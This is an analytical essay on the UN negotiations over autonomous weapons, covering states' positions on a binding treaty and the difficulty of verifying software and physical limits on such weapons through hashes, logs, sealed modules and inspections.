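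Estimates of support for a treaty differ. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, including 70 members of the convention, or 55 per cent of its membership. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, puts support for binding rules at around 100 countries. The ICRC says 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. The largest figure probably overstates support for a treaty, because an instrument need not be binding.

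Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully, that each state should choose its own form of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia offered no evidence for the last claim, though it could be true of a weapon that identifies tanks more accurately than a tired crew. If each state chose its own form of control, a state could treat "a warm body" at the controls as sufficient.

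The United States wanted the experts to explain how existing law applies and identify measures that would help states obey it. It asked for several years for this work, with more meetings and specialist subgroups, and suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. Its position was more constructive than Russia's, although a long programme of technical work can also postpone a decision on binding rules.

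Türkiye went further in September and said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. It accepted the report on the understanding that "must" reflected only a state's existing duties, and that human control did not mean constant direct control. Khaama Press lists Israel with the United States and Russia as opponents of the treaty states' approach, but does not give Israel's reasons.

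Four news accounts of who blocked a stronger mandate all name Russia and the United States, and differ mainly in emphasis. Only the Guardian, as relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, singles out Russia's tactics, reporting that it actively obstructed stricter limits and dragged out the talks. It adds that the United States also failed to support binding rules. The Associated Press, as relayed by NetNewsLedger, reports that campaigners blamed major military powers including both countries. The Swiss broadcaster RTS, as summarised by Yeni Şafak, names the same two as opponents, and Reuters adds Israel. Who objected most forcefully may not matter much under a consensus rule, because the United States or Israel could still have refused if Russia had given way. Türkiye might have done so too if it had kept to its September position.

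The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and still wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The mandate requires the experts to deliver a product by a set date, which is an improvement on open-ended discussion. But the same states can use the same rule to block a binding protocol in 2028, and armies can buy many weapons before then.

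### Checking a limit from outside

Compliance with even a binding treaty would be hard to check. A geofence or target profile is software, so two guns can look identical even if one fires only at vehicles and the other at anyone. The owner can also change the software quickly, as DJI's customers did by installing an update.

Under Directive 3000.09, the forces may use a weapon only after tests have shown that technicians can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety rule, because a slow repair would leave a faulty weapon in service. But easy reprogramming would also let an army load a wider target profile in an afternoon. The directive also requires tests after software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, but the department runs those tests itself.

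The December draft likewise relied on states to test their own weapons, review their legality and investigate incidents. It encouraged them to share their practices as far as military and commercial secrecy allowed. Türkiye insisted that the final report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. Any outside check would have to work without that code and data unless states overcame Türkiye's objection.

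Inspectors could check software without reading it by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes. They would compare the hash of a gun's software with that of an approved version, which somebody would have to examine first. They would also need their own equipment to read the gun's memory, because altered software could report the old hash.

A hash verifies a gun's software only at the time of inspection. If an army had removed the limits from 50 of its 1,000 guns, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered gun. But if the army could restore the approved software before the checks began, the inspectors would find no altered guns even if they checked all 1,000.

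A log can cover the time between inspections. Each entry would record the gun's position, its current boundary, what its sensors detected, whether it fired, and the hash of the previous entry. Changing an old entry would change every later hash. The army could deposit the latest hash with an outside body every day without revealing any secrets. If it did, it could not rewrite its records undetected after a disputed attack.

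The deposited hashes would not prove that the log entries were accurate when written. An army could feed false data to the recorder or operate some guns without one. A drone may destroy its log when it explodes. A surviving log is better evidence of whether a machine crossed a boundary than of whether it chose the right person.

Designers could make the hardware tamper-evident by putting the boundary and the trigger lock in a sealed module that shows damage if opened. The directive already requires protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. That protection is meant to keep out unauthorised people, whereas a treaty would have to guard against the weapon's owner, who has a workshop and plenty of time. The owner might leave the seal intact and run a new wire from the computer to the trigger. Inspectors would have to examine the wiring as well, and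 return often enough to discover a broken seal while it still mattered. The army would also worry that a foreign-built module contained a hidden off switch.

Physical limits, such as a magazine, a mount, a fuel tank or a metal stop, are easier to check than software limits because an inspector can measure them, and replacing them takes labour. One person could send new software to 500 guns in minutes. If fitting a larger magazine took a technician four hours, twenty technicians would need 100 hours each to convert all 500, and other states might notice. But physical limits are crude. A stop can keep a gun from turning towards a village, but it does not adjust if the villagers move, and a ten-round magazine does little to limit firing if there is a full crate of ammunition beside it.

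Some limits on target type can also be physical. A munition whose only sensor is a radio receiver cannot find a person on foot, whatever software it runs, so inspectors could check part of the ICRC's proposed ban by looking for cameras and heat sensors. This would work for a weapon like the Harpy but not for most border guns, which need cameras so that an operator can see who is there before firing. With different software, the same cameras could pick out people as targets.
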